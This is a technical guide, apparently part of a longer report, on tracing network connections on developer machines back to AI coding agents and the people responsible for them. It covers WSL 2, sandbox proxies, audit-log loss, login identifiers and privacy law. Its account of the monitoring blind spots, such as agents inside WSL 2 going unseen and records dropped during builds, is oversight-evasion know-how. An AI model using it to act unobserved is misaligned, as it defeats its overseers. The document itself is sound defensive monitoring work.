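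The translation table still identifies the container if the host translates its address. To trace the traffic to curl within the container, the team needs gVisor's own monitoring, which can send records of system calls and the processes that made them to a collector outside the sandbox. If a team sees complete host records for most containers but none for one group, it should check whether that group runs under gVisor.

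### A virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the host has no process record for curl running inside it. What appears on the host instead depends on how the virtual machine connects to the network.

In a field test by Haas and colleagues, some Linux machines ran Windows in a virtual machine behind NAT, and osquery ran only on the Linux side. The system attributed all the Windows traffic, about 7,900 flows or 2.29% of the total, to the virtualisation program. Zeek could still use identifiers in the packets to determine which Windows program produced 0.01% of all flows, a few dozen at most.

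These flows count as successes in the study's coverage figures because the system found a user and the process that held the socket for each one. A team that reports its own coverage should list virtualisation programs and other relays separately, since an investigator who gets only a relay's name still doesn't know which program made the request. A single process that seems to contact many unrelated services may be such a relay.

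The agent that Canale and Soulis ran inside Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL 2) left even less evidence on the host. Their detectors missed it in all five runs because its processes and sockets were inside the virtual machine and did not appear in Windows' own tables.

The two results probably differ because the address translation happens in different places. Some virtualisation programs relay a guest's traffic through their own ordinary sockets, which the host can attribute to the program. By default, WSL 2 hands its packets to a virtual network switch in Windows, which translates the addresses without opening a socket. Zeek then logs a flow from the laptop's address, and no Windows process appears to own it. In a third arrangement, bridging, the virtual machine gets its own address on the office network. It looks like a separate computer to the sensor, so the team has to record in its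 list of hosts which laptop the virtual machine runs on.

WSL 2 is a fairly common setup for coding agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs commands on Windows without its built-in sandbox, so developers who want the sandbox must run Claude Code inside WSL 2. Codex has a setting that keeps its editor extension in WSL 2 whenever WSL 2 is available. Developers who run agents this way get better isolation, but the agents do not appear in the Windows records. Codex also has a native Windows sandbox that runs commands under dedicated local accounts, according to InfoQ (2026). These commands are Windows processes, so Sysmon can still record them.

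The remedy is a sensor inside the guest, such as osquery with kernel probes on WSL 2. It records curl, its parent process and its command line, but it records the guest's address, so the team must still translate that address or match records by destination and time. The guest's clock may also differ from the host's, particularly after a laptop wakes from sleep. If a service creates a virtual machine for each task and deletes it afterward, the sensor has to be built into the machine's image and send its records elsewhere before the deletion.

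Docker Desktop for Mac and Windows runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine. The translation table and process records from the container example are in that virtual machine, so a collector running on macOS or Windows won't find them.

### A local proxy

Claude Code and Codex can both send traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy on the same machine, mainly to control which sites the commands can reach.

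Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, a command on Linux runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. A Unix domain socket, which joins two programs on one machine without using addresses or ports, connects the command to the proxy. On a Mac, the sandbox by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy. Claude Code sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` so that curl and similar tools use the proxy.

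When a sandboxed curl fetches the page, the following happens:

1. curl asks the proxy for a connection to www.taosecurity.com on port 443.
2. The proxy checks that name against the allowed and denied domains.
3. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its address and opens a connection to 13.32.202.2.
4. curl sets up TLS with the web server through this connection, while the proxy copies the encrypted data in both directions.

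The proxy opens the socket to CloudFront and does the name lookup, while curl has only a local connection. Anthropic does not say whether the proxy is a separate process or part of Claude Code's main one, so a team should run a test fetch to find out. If the proxy is part of the main process, the page fetch and the calls to the model will have the same pid.

By default, this proxy doesn't decrypt TLS, so Zeek sees the opening message curl wrote, with curl's fingerprint. A Node.js program that appears to send a curl fingerprint is probably relaying curl's traffic. This clue disappears if the team turns on an experimental setting that makes the proxy decrypt connections. Claude Code requires that setting for a feature that keeps real passwords and keys away from sandboxed commands.

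Process trees are less useful for tracing traffic through proxies than through some other relays. Haas and colleagues used them to detect people logging in through one machine to reach another. When a machine had both an incoming and an outgoing SSH connection, their system checked whether the process with the outgoing connection was a child of the process with the incoming one. This works because an SSH server starts a separate process for each login. A proxy may serve every command from one process, in which case the tree can't show which incoming connection led to which outgoing one.

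The sandbox also covers only part of what Claude Code does. The WebFetch tool runs inside the Claude Code process. Local MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run at set points in a session) run as separate processes outside the sandbox. These processes connect directly unless something else on the machine sends their traffic through a proxy. One session can therefore fetch the same page in three ways, and the host's records will list a different owner for each. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox so that one boundary covers all of these.

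The protocol can help separate traffic that starts inside the sandbox from traffic that starts outside it. Only TCP traffic can leave the sandbox, so a QUIC connection from the agent's process tree must have come from a process outside the sandbox, such as an MCP server.

### What the proxy's log has to contain

To link the two sides, the proxy should log the time, the requested host name, the local port of its outgoing connection and some identifier for the client. The outgoing port allows an exact match with Zeek's flow, but the client identifier is harder to get. On a Mac, curl connects over the ordinary local network interface, so its port can serve as the identifier. On Linux, the Unix domain socket has no port, and the connection to the proxy comes from the relay program rather than from curl.

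Claude Code lets a team replace the built-in proxy with its own to log the traffic. The port is configurable, so the team could give each session a different port and get a separate log for each. Commands within one session would still be mixed together, and the team would have to separate them by host name and time. But Claude Code's own domain rules and approval prompts stop applying to traffic sent to the replacement, so the new proxy has to enforce those limits itself.

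When a command in Claude Code's auto mode needs hosts that the sandbox doesn't already allow, the model lists them with the command, and a classifier (a second model) reviews both together. If the team keeps those lists, it can look up which command was expected to contact which host, although commands that list the same host are still hard to tell apart.

Codex is different by default, because its local sandbox gives commands no network access at all. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, describes two settings that together decide what a host record will contain:

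| Command network access | Network proxy | What happens when a sandboxed curl fetches a page |
|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | No flow leaves the machine |
| On | Off | curl connects directly and owns the flow |
| On | On | The proxy owns the flow |

The investigator therefore needs to know how Codex was configured on that machine at that time. With the default settings, a flow to CloudFront can't have come from a sandboxed command, so it must have come from the developer, another program or a command that someone approved to run with network access. With the proxy on, curl's record will show a connection to the local machine. According to *zerobox-network-proxy 0.3.3*, a software package that includes a copy of the Codex proxy, the default ports are 3128 for web traffic and 8081 for SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol. A socket record whose remote end is 127.0.0.1 on one of these ports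 is a good sign that the real destination is in the proxy's log.

Codex can send the proxy's allow and deny decisions to a company's log store, along with tool approvals and results (OpenAI, 2026). The export is off by default, so the team has to turn it on before it needs the records. Codex sends events in batches, so the join should use the time each event occurred, not the time it arrived.

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents, combines a virtual machine with a proxy. *Docker Sandboxes* (2026), an overview of the design, places the proxy in `sandboxd`, a background process on the host. The host's records will therefore name `sandboxd` for traffic from every sandbox. *Policies*, a page from Docker's documentation, describes a log that can be filtered by sandbox name. The log also shows whether the program connected to the proxy explicitly, the proxy intercepted the connection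 automatically, or the traffic was not a web request. The team can use this log to trace traffic to one sandbox, where a sensor could then identify the process.

A company may also require all traffic to pass through its own proxy. Claude Code's built-in proxy can forward allowed connections to one, and Docker's *Configure an upstream proxy* describes an experimental version of the same feature. A sensor between the laptop and the company's proxy logs the proxy's address as the destination, not CloudFront's. A sensor beyond the company's proxy logs CloudFront's address as the destination but the proxy's as the source. The team has to join the company proxy's log first, then the local proxy's, then the records for curl. If either proxy's log lacks the port of its outgoing connection, the team has to match that step by name and time, which can leave several candidates on a busy network.

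### Requests from the provider's servers

Some tools never connect to websites from the laptop. By default, for example, Codex's web search gets its results from a cached index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, instead of fetching the live pages. The laptop has a flow to OpenAI but none to the site whose text the model reads. OpenAI may have fetched that page days earlier for reasons unrelated to this user, so even the site's own log might have no request that corresponds to the search.

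By contrast, Claude Code's WebFetch runs in the local process, so the laptop itself connects to the site. By default, it first contacts `api.anthropic.com` for a safety check on the domain. An investigator who sees "web search" or "web fetch" in an agent's log therefore needs to know which product and tool was used before deciding which flow to look for.

MCP servers can also run either on the developer's machine or elsewhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells customers to set network rules according to where each tool connection runs. If an MCP server runs on the customer's own machines, the team can use its usual host records. If the server is remote, the team's sensor records only the connection to it, and any page the server then fetches appears in the server operator's records.

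The whole agent may also run on the provider's machines. A Claude Code cloud session runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, and Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. By default, Codex's containers can reach the network while they install software but not while the agent works. The developer's laptop might show only a browser connected to the provider, or nothing at all if the developer started the job from a phone. Anthropic also lets organisations run Claude Code cloud sessions on their own machines, where they can install sensors.

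The team depends on the provider's records for everything that runs at the provider. OpenAI offers Codex activity logs to business and education customers through its compliance platform. These logs can show that a tool ran and when, but the team can't check them against flow records because the tool's traffic never crossed its network.

A tool that runs on the provider's servers leaves a call in the agent's log but no matching flow in Zeek, whereas the other cases leave a flow with no process. A failed sensor or a blocked connection could look the same. The quickest check is to run the tool against a web server the team controls and look at the source address in that server's log. It will be the office's public address if the request came from the team's own network, or a provider's address if it came from the provider. If no request arrives, the tool may have used a cache.

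## Running the system across many machines

So far the team has traced connections on one laptop. A company with hundreds of machines has to send the host records from all of them to a central machine and join them to Zeek's flows. Records can go missing if the central machine falls behind, or if a busy host discards events before any program reads them. In both cases the investigator sees the same thing, a flow with no process.

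### The load test behind the 870-host figure

Haas and colleagues measured how much load each host adds to Zeek. They wrote a simplified osquery in Python that invented processes and sockets, and ran many copies of it on ten computers. Each copy sent four events a second to Zeek, which ran on a separate computer with 8 GB of memory and an Intel i5-2400, a desktop processor from 2011. Each setup ran for 20 minutes. Zeek's load rose linearly with the number of hosts, by 0.11% of the processor and 0.45 MB of memory per host.

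According to the paper's abstract, one Zeek instance can manage more than 870 hosts. That number comes from extrapolating the linear trend in processor use to 100%, and the body of the paper describes it as theoretical. Memory would not be the limit, since 870 hosts would need only about 390 MB.

A team shouldn't plan to run Zeek at that level, because any burst would create a backlog that Zeek had no spare capacity to clear, and real-time matching fails when host records arrive late. Haas and colleagues don't say how much network traffic Zeek was analysing during the test. On a working sensor, that analysis would leave less processor time for handling host records. A modern server should handle more hosts, but a team would have to measure how many.

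For larger networks, Haas and colleagues divide Zeek's work into two roles. An *authoritative* instance defines the queries and receives the results, while a *proxy* passes the queries to the hosts connected to it. A team can give a resource-intensive analysis its own authoritative instance, split the hosts into groups with one authoritative instance each, or add proxies so that each maintains fewer connections. Haas and colleagues proposed this design but did not measure it.

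When hosts are split across instances, a flow and its host records must still reach the same instance. If a laptop reports to one instance but connects through a network that another one monitors, neither can match the flow to its host records alone. Sending everything to a central store avoids the problem, but the store must then handle the full event rate.

### A capacity estimate with agents

At four events a second each, 870 hosts produce 3,480 events a second, which can serve as a rough ceiling for that Zeek machine. That would cover almost 8,000 office machines like those in the field test at the published average of about 26 events a minute, but only 725 at the corrected average of 4.8 events a second.

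Agents issue commands more often than people do, and *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) provides a starting point for estimating the difference. The researchers monitored a Harvard research cluster for almost four weeks in July 2026. Agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, compared with 0.17 for people. Agents and people used the same accounts, so the researchers counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program. Their monitor read the process table five times a second and missed some short-lived processes, so the true rates are probably higher.

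Suppose a company has 500 machines, and 100 of them run agents. In this table, the 4.8 events a second and the 3.53 commands a minute come from measurements, and the other numbers are assumptions.

| Case | What the 100 agent machines do | Events a second from all 500 | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | Ordinary office work | 2,400 | 69% |
| Light use | One agent each, 10 events per command | 2,459 | 71% |
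| Several agents | Four agents each, 50 events per command | 3,577 | 103% |
| Builds and tests | Light use, plus a build or test run 5% of the time at 500 events a second | 4,959 | 142% |

An agent that runs a few simple commands a minute adds little load, but builds and test runs add a lot because they can start hundreds of programs in a few seconds. In the last case, Zeek can handle two builds at once, but an average of five are running. If the builds start independently, Zeek is overloaded 88% of the time.

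In the AgentCgroup tests, Zheng and colleagues found that agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other. The longest series had 56 runs. On the Harvard cluster, agents often waited for a job by checking its status in a tight loop, and each check starts another process. They also kept working through nights and weekends, so a Zeek machine that falls behind during the day may not be able to catch up overnight.

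A team can replace the assumptions with measured event rates by recording a few agent machines for a week. It should size the system for the busiest minutes, because a weekly average would smooth out the spikes caused by builds.

### How a busy host loses records

The kernel produces audit events faster than a program can write them to disk or send them over the network, so it first puts them in a buffer. Linux Audit uses one buffer for the whole machine. *Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing in real-time systems, describes how the kernel adds a record to this buffer and lets the audited program continue, while two background tasks move the records out later.

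Suppose programs produce *p* events a second, the collector removes *c*, and the buffer holds *B*. If *p* is greater than *c*, the buffer fills after *B*/(*p* − *c*) seconds, and the collector then loses a share of events equal to 1 − *c*/*p*. With 100,000 events a second coming in and 20,000 going out, a buffer with room for 77,000 fills in about one second, and one twice that size fills in about two. In both cases, the collector then loses 80% of events.

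Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, measured how many events three Linux monitoring tools, Linux Audit, Sysdig and LTTng, dropped on deliberately overloaded machines. A script ran one process per core, each calling `write` repeatedly, and the tools had the largest buffers the machines could support. On a 32-core machine, at 1.6 million events a second per core, Linux Audit dropped 99% of events, Sysdig 88% and LTTng 52%. Each tool used a single thread to process the events from all 32 cores. On a single-core machine, Linux Audit still dropped 99%, while Sysdig dropped about a quarter and LTTng none.

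No ordinary agent would produce anything close to that load. The rate per core is more than 300,000 times that of a whole office machine in the zeek-osquery test, which recorded program starts and sockets but not every `write`. However, Linux Audit dropped nearly everything even when the script ran at 1% of its top speed.

In another experiment, closer to real use, Jiang and colleagues had 20 simulated visitors load a social networking site, then broke into a different application on the same server and opened a connection from it. In 120 attempts, Sysdig and Linux Audit missed this connection every time, and LTTng missed it 107 times. The social networking site caused the overload, but the missing record was of the other application. Similarly, a build that an agent starts on the laptop could cause the team to lose its record of curl, or of something the developer ran by hand.

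Tracers can also lose events when the event rate is lower. *Diagnosing applications' I/O behavior through system call observability* (2023) describes an eBPF tracer that ran alongside a busy database and discarded 3.5% of 549 million system calls, despite a 256 MiB buffer for each core. The run took 3 hours and 48 minutes without tracing, so the average was at most about 40,000 calls a second.

In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) found that Linux Audit lost no records on two single-threaded workloads but made them five to eight times slower. On the same workloads, Sysdig captured everything only after the researchers slowed the programs to about a third of their normal speed. When Linux Audit's buffer is full, the kernel can make a program wait for space, and the backlog wait time setting limits how long. A team that uses Linux Audit therefore has to choose between slow tools and missing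 records.

Newer collectors do much better. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared their own system, Nitro, with eAudit and with QuickLog2, which adds cryptographic signing to Linux Audit. Nitro and eAudit both use eBPF. These are the shares of log data lost with 16 threads running:

| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that runs a tiny program repeatedly | 90% | 0.16% | 0.14% |
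| A web server | 95% | 0.87% | 0.52% |
| Reads and writes in a tight loop | 98% | 4.94% | 2.17% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 31% | 0% | 0% |

Of these workloads, compiling the kernel is probably the closest to a coding agent's heavy work. Signing may cause some of QuickLog2's losses, so its column isn't a reliable measure of plain Linux Audit's losses.

Systems that use eBPF can still lose most of their logs. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tested five research systems that record how processes, files and connections affect one another. Four, including two built on eBPF, lost 90–100% of their logs in most workloads. Only eAudit lost no logs, and it leaves building a graph of these relations for later. It is open source, but Houssel and colleagues list it as unmaintained.

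All these systems record many kinds of activity. eAudit, for example, records about 80 system calls, including every read and write. A team that needs only program starts and connections will have far fewer events and should lose fewer. *Towards an Open Format for Scalable System Telemetry* (2021) recommends narrow rules for Linux Audit after finding that a collector based on it missed events under load. Recording fewer system calls is the easiest remedy, so it makes sense to try it before the ones below.

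### Reducing the load, and what each method hides

| Method | What it relieves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Record only the agent's processes | Kernel buffer, network, central machine | Other programs that contacted the same address |
| Match on the host and send the result | Network, central machine | The events needed to check or redo a match |
| Give each thread its own buffer | Loss caused by other programs | Recent activity, until the buffer empties |
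| Remove repeated events | Kernel buffer, network, central machine | How many times something happened |
| Keep a sample | Everything after the sampling point | Most tools that ran only once |

**Recording only the agent's processes.** If the team starts an agent in its own control group, the programs that the agent starts normally join the same group. Since version 6.0, Linux can run certain eBPF programs only for processes in one control group. Houssel and colleagues tested this with two identical containers, only one of which they wanted to monitor. For a workload that started many processes, filtering before the eBPF program ran added 0.45% to processor time, filtering inside the program added 0.85%, and discarding the unwanted events afterwards added 1.66%.

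This filter would miss a container that Docker's background service starts for the agent, because that container gets a different group. It can also make a wrong match look certain. Suppose the host records lack local ports, and both the agent's curl and the developer's browser contact CloudFront. Complete records would give each flow two candidates, but the filter keeps only curl's record, so both flows appear to belong to curl. Full five-tuples prevent this mistake, leaving the browser's flow without a match.

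Matching flows to processes on each host would reduce the number of records the host sends. In the zeek-osquery field test, hosts sent about 3.6 million process, socket and user events for 344,366 flows, or more than ten per flow. Sending one matched record per flow instead would cut that number by about 90%. The host would still need to read every event from the kernel, so events could still be lost at that step. If the matching code has a bug, the team can correct old results only if the host has kept the events.

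Jiang and colleagues' system, NoDrop, gives each thread its own buffer. When the buffer fills, the thread must stop and process its own records, so a busy program slows itself down and can't displace other programs' records. NoDrop lost no events in any test. It slowed applications by 6.58% on average compared with Linux without auditing, and by as much as 33.5% on a benchmark that imitates a mail server. A program that generates few records may take a long time to fill its buffer, so its records can arrive too late for real-time matching.

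eAudit and Nitro instead use a small buffer for each core and a larger shared one. To size the shared buffer, Zhao and colleagues use this rule:

*S*ᵣ ≥ *T*ᵣ × *N* × *S*ₚ / *T*ₚ

Here *N* is the number of cores, *S*ₚ is the size of each core's buffer, *T*ₚ is how often that buffer empties into the shared one, and *T*ᵣ is how often the shared one empties. With 36 cores, 32 KB each, and intervals of 0.2 seconds and 1 second, the minimum size for the shared buffer is about 5.8 MB, and the actual size used was 64 MB.

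Large buffers are a security risk because an intruder who takes over the machine can erase whatever is still in memory. Sekar and colleagues stopped their workloads at random moments and found between 52,000 and 435,000 records still buffered in the older systems. eAudit cut this number by a factor of about 100, and it sends the most important events first.

**Removing repeated events.** A variant of Nitro drops an event if the same process made the same system call with the same arguments within the past second. This reduced Nitro's overhead by a further 34% on average. It suits repeated file reads but could leave several network flows sharing one record. A script that opens and closes several connections to one server within a second may reuse the same descriptor each time, which would make the calls look identical.

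A collector that keeps a random 10% of events will keep both the process record and the socket record for only 1% of connections. Keeping all the events from 10% of process trees raises that to 10%, but a tool that an agent ran once will still be missing nine times out of ten. Sampling can show which tools are common across a company, but it is a poor basis for investigating a particular connection.

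### Noticing that records are missing

Linux Audit counts the records it drops, and `auditctl -s` prints the total as `lost`. The team should collect this number from every host and raise an alert when it increases. Some programs also log the problem themselves. According to pkg.go.dev's *go audit*, the documentation for another audit collector, the error "no buffer space available" means events are arriving faster than the program can read them. A collector that keeps one processor core fully busy is another warning sign. Sekar and colleagues noticed that one system began to drop records whenever its logging process reached 100% CPU use.

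These counters cover only the host. To detect loss on the way to the central store, each host can number its outgoing records so that a gap in the numbers shows how many are missing.

A host that stops sending altogether leaves no gap, so detecting it requires a heartbeat, a message sent on a schedule even when there is nothing to report. Agent Detector writes a summary, event 100, after each hourly scan. Canale and Soulis suggest raising an alert if a machine sends none for more than a day. They also advise accepting the event only if it carries the identifier of Windows' SYSTEM account, since any program the user runs could write a fake event.

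A heartbeat shows that the collector is running, but not that its records are complete. Houssel and colleagues measured completeness by producing a known number of events and counting how many reached the log:

loss = 1 − *n*(recorded) / *n*(expected)

A team can test its collectors by having each host make 20 short connections to a company server every hour and checking how many are recorded. Some of these tests should run during builds, because an idle machine will pass almost every time. A perfect result is still weak evidence, since a collector that loses 10% of events would record all 20 connections 12% of the time.

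The team should store the times of any known event loss with the host records. Someone who later finds a flow with no matching process can then check whether the laptop was dropping events at the time.

### How long to keep the records

Full system call logs take up a lot of storage. In three minutes, one of Sekar and colleagues' workloads produced 9 GB of logs with Sysdig and 26 GB with Linux Audit. They estimate that a host running at a tenth of that rate would produce over 400 GB a day.

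Program starts and connections take far less space. An office machine that produces 4.8 events a second, monitored for the field test's 6 hours and 21 minutes a day, generates about 110,000 events daily. At an assumed 500 bytes per event, that is 55 MB a day, and a thousand such machines would fill about 5 TB in 90 days. Many companies could afford to keep that much, and keeping it helps security because victims often discover intrusions months later. Employee privacy is a stronger reason than storage to delete records sooner, because the records describe what particular employees do all day.

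Canale and Soulis write of their own detector that even an hourly note that a tool is active on someone's laptop builds up into a timeline of when that person works with an agent. Host records of every program and connection give a far more detailed timeline. That timeline can also mislead, because an agent that runs overnight under a developer's account makes the developer appear to be working. Canale and Soulis therefore treat the retention period, and the choice of who may search the records, as part of the system's design.

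A team could keep full command lines for a few weeks and only the program name, account and destination for longer. Command lines are the most revealing field because they can contain whole web addresses, file names and passwords. After the team deletes them, an investigator looking into an old connection would learn that curl contacted CloudFront but not which page it requested.

### What Agent Detector leaves out, and what it tells the user

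Agent Detector never reads prompts, conversations or the contents of files. It checks an AI tool's history folder only for the time it last changed. Before it saves a command line, it masks access tokens, API keys in known formats and passwords inside web addresses. If a setting points an agent to a particular model service, Agent Detector keeps only the host name from the address. It briefly reads some secrets into memory while filtering them, but it doesn't store or send them.

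When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool with enough confidence, it opens a window that lists the tools it detected and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box before the window will close. Agent Detector then logs the user's identifier, the tools and the version of the text. It doesn't block anything, and the notice returns after every scan that still finds the tool. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly notices may annoy people. They also say the log entry doesn't prove that anyone read the text, because any program running under the user's account could write the entry.

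Their legal discussion covers the European Union and France. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, they expect a private employer to rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems. They reject consent as a legal basis because employees can rarely refuse freely, so a ticked consent box is evidence only that the company informed the user. The employer must collect no more than it needs and tell staff about the collection. For a sensor that runs on every laptop every hour, they advise assuming that the law also requires a formal assessment of the risks to employees.

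In France, employers must tell employees about a monitoring tool before using it to collect information about them. Employers with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing the tool. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check for less intrusive means. This is a serious obstacle to recording every process and connection continuously, and a reason to consider recording only the agent's own control group, despite the gaps this leaves.

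Agent Detector also has a silent mode, which lets a company measure false alarms on a pilot group before anyone sees a notice. Canale and Soulis would start such a pilot only after informing and consulting the staff. The reports list tools without user names, but Canale and Soulis would still treat them as personal data because a laptop usually belongs to one person.

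## Moving from an account to a responsible person

The laptop's records show that curl ran under the account `dev`, and the staff list shows which developer uses that account. The developer may still have had nothing to do with the connection. An agent could have opened it overnight under the same account. On a server, the account might belong to a service that forty people use. How much an account name reveals depends mainly on how the company has set up its agents:

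| Arrangement | What the host record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs under its user's account | The user's account, for the agent's processes and the user's own | Whether the user or the agent opened the connection |
| Several people share an agent that runs under a service account | The service account | Which of them made the request |
| The agent has its own account | The agent's account | Whom the agent was working for |

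### An agent under its user's account

Coding agents on developers' machines usually run under the developer's own account. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, warns that agents' actions often can't be told apart from their users', which creates gaps in accountability.

On the host, the process tree is the best way to tell the agent's actions from the user's, because curl will normally descend from either the agent or an ordinary terminal. The tree is less help when a program detaches from its parent, or when the agent asks a program that is already running, such as a browser, to open the page. If one agent process is following several instructions, even a complete tree doesn't show which of them led to a given request.

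Login records can show whether the developer was at the laptop. Windows can log when someone locks or unlocks the screen (events 4800 and 4801), if the company turns on the audit setting for it. If the laptop was locked from 6 p.m. until 8 a.m. and curl ran at 3 a.m., nobody typed the command at the keyboard. The team should also check for remote logins, because a person can work on a locked machine over SSH. An unlocked screen is weaker evidence, since the developer may have been using another window while the agent worked.

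An inventory of agents may not separate sessions that a person is watching from those that a timer started either. Microsoft Defender defines an agent as a combination of user, device and agent type. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender lists one agent, so watched and timed sessions would share an entry. Claude Code on the developer's second laptop would get its own. According to Microsoft, each entry includes the related process, the device, the user and the time Defender first saw the agent. It also shows whether the agent approves its own actions. If the agent does, the team shouldn't assume that anyone agreed to a particular connection.

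### Login identifiers on Linux

Linux keeps a second account number with each process, which the audit system calls the *loginuid* or `auid`. The login software sets it when someone logs in. Every process started from that login inherits the number and keeps it even after switching to another account. osquery's process and socket event tables have an `auid` column, so a team that collects those events already has the number.

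These are the usual values if the developer's account is `dev`:

| How curl starts | Account | Login identifier |
|---|---|---|
| From the developer's terminal, or from an agent started there | `dev` | `dev` |
| The same agent runs `sudo -u deploy curl` | `deploy` | `dev` |
| From a scheduled cron job that belongs to `dev` | `dev` | `dev`, on most distributions |
| From a system service that started with the machine | The service's account | Unset |
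| In a container that Docker started | The container's user | Unset |
| On the build server, after the agent logs in there as `ci` | `ci` | `ci` |

The login identifier helps most in the second row. The account column shows only `deploy`, which several people may be able to use, but the identifier leads back to `dev`. It doesn't distinguish the developer from the agent, because both descend from the same login. Linux also numbers each login session, so the team can at least tell a session that began at nine in the morning from an overnight cron job.

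Background services usually have no login identifier because nobody logged in to start them. Linux records the identifier as 4294967295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits, when it is unset, and a query that doesn't exclude this value may treat it as an account number. Processes in Docker containers also have no identifier because they inherit the unset value from Docker's background service. Podman normally starts containers from the user's own process, so the containers' processes keep the user's identifier.

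A wrong identifier can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose an engineer starts a shared agent from a terminal and leaves it running for the whole office. Every connection it makes for a colleague will carry the engineer's login identifier, and nothing in the record will look unusual. Starting shared agents as system services avoids this because it leaves the login identifier unset, so the investigator knows to look elsewhere.

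The identifier also doesn't travel between machines. When the agent logs in to the build server as `ci`, the server sets a new identifier for that login. To get back to the laptop, the team can use the server's SSH log:

```text
Accepted publickey for ci from 192.168.4.142 port 40112 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:...
```

The address and port in the log line match the laptop's socket record, which leads to the SSH process, its parent and its login identifier. The line ends with the fingerprint of the key used to log in. If each person and each agent has a separate key, the fingerprint narrows the search even when the laptop has no socket record.

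A program with the right administrator privilege can normally change a login identifier. The command `auditctl --loginuid-immutable` prevents changes once the identifier is set, though it can cause problems in some containers.

### A shared agent under a service account

Suppose a company runs an agent on a server under the account `agent-svc`, and forty employees can give it work through a chat channel. The server's records can correctly attribute a connection to `agent-svc` without showing which employee's request led to it. If twelve employees had requests in progress when the connection was made, its timing narrows the candidates from forty to twelve.

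As with a shared tool container, the agent's software has to record who sent each request and pass a request number to the tool. The software can put the number in an environment variable when it starts a program, and a collector can copy the variable when each process starts. A long-running tool that handles everyone's requests in one process has to log each request's number itself, because its environment was fixed when it started.

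Sometimes more than one person is responsible for an agent's traffic. In a group chat, one employee might ask the agent to investigate a failed payment, and another might ask it to check the bank's status page as well. A log with a single field for the requester would omit one of them. South notes that people in such groups may share one context but have different permissions, and that no popular protocol supports agents of this kind.

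Activity under a service account may have no person behind it. Canale and Soulis found that Agent Detector listed AI tools' sandbox services as active under SYSTEM, the built-in account that Windows uses for its own services. These services could have been running without anyone using the tools. The results show only that a service was running on the machine, which is not enough to attribute the activity to a person, even on a laptop with one regular user.

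### An agent with its own account

A separate account for the agent solves the first problem in the table, because the agent's processes no longer look like the user's. Windows now offers such accounts, but whether an agent has one depends on how it runs.

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate standard account for agents, which Microsoft introduced first with its own Copilot Actions, a feature that carries out tasks on the user's PC. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) adds that the setting was a preview that was off by default and that only an administrator could turn on. Once on, it applied to everyone who used the device.

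Microsoft then introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which lets developers choose how to isolate an agent. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (Microsoft, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of isolation that leave different records. With *session isolation*, the agent runs in a separate Windows session under a distinct user account, and Windows attributes all the container's activity to that account. The account can be local to the machine or come from Entra, Microsoft's directory of company accounts. With *process isolation*, the restricted process stays within the user's own environment. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is fast, and GitHub's command-line coding agent has adopted it.

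A coding agent on Windows may therefore be well contained and still appear under the developer's account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes the coding agent as running in the user's session, with processes and tokens that "can be tagged for attribution". Those tags are useful here only if a collector records them. MXC was generally available by October 2026, but Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, still said that Windows would "soon" let Entra help distinguish agent activity from user activity.

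To check whether an agent has its own account, a team can have it make a test connection and look at the `User` field in Sysmon's event 3. If the field contains the developer's name, the agent doesn't have its own account for that connection, whatever isolation it uses. For commands that Codex runs under dedicated local accounts in its Windows sandbox, the field should contain the name of one of those accounts.

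An investigator still has to link the agent's account to a person. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes the Entra Agent ID, a directory identity with owners, sign-in logs and a risk score, for agents that a company manages through Microsoft's tools. In November, Microsoft (2026) began extending these identities to agents on other companies' platforms, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It also announced controls that can restrict a risky agent without cutting off the employee's access.

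The owner listed in a directory may be the engineer who registered the agent months ago, even if a colleague gave it work this morning. The owner is the right person to ask for the agent's logs, but the directory entry isn't evidence that the owner wanted the connection. If the company creates an account for each user's agent, it should keep a dated list of who was assigned each agent, because the user may have changed by the time an investigator looks. On Linux, it should also avoid reusing account numbers, since old records may contain only the number.

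### Credentials that name the user and the agent

Host accounts alone are not enough, because the agent also has to identify itself to the services it uses. Many services accept a *token*, a signed piece of data that identifies the requester and specifies what they may do. If the agent uses the developer's ordinary token, the service's log will contain only the developer's name.

OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program access to an account, has an extension called RFC 8693 that distinguishes two cases. In *impersonation*, the program receives a token that makes it look like the user. In *delegation*, the token names the user and also the program acting for that user. South recommends that agents use delegation. A delegated token might contain:

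```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://wiki.example.com",
  "sub": "dev@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" },
  "scope": "pages.read",
  "jti": "7c1e93d2"
}
```

Here `sub` names the developer, `act` names the agent making the request on the developer's behalf, and `jti` is the token's unique ID. The login server signs the token, so the agent can't change either name without invalidating the signature.

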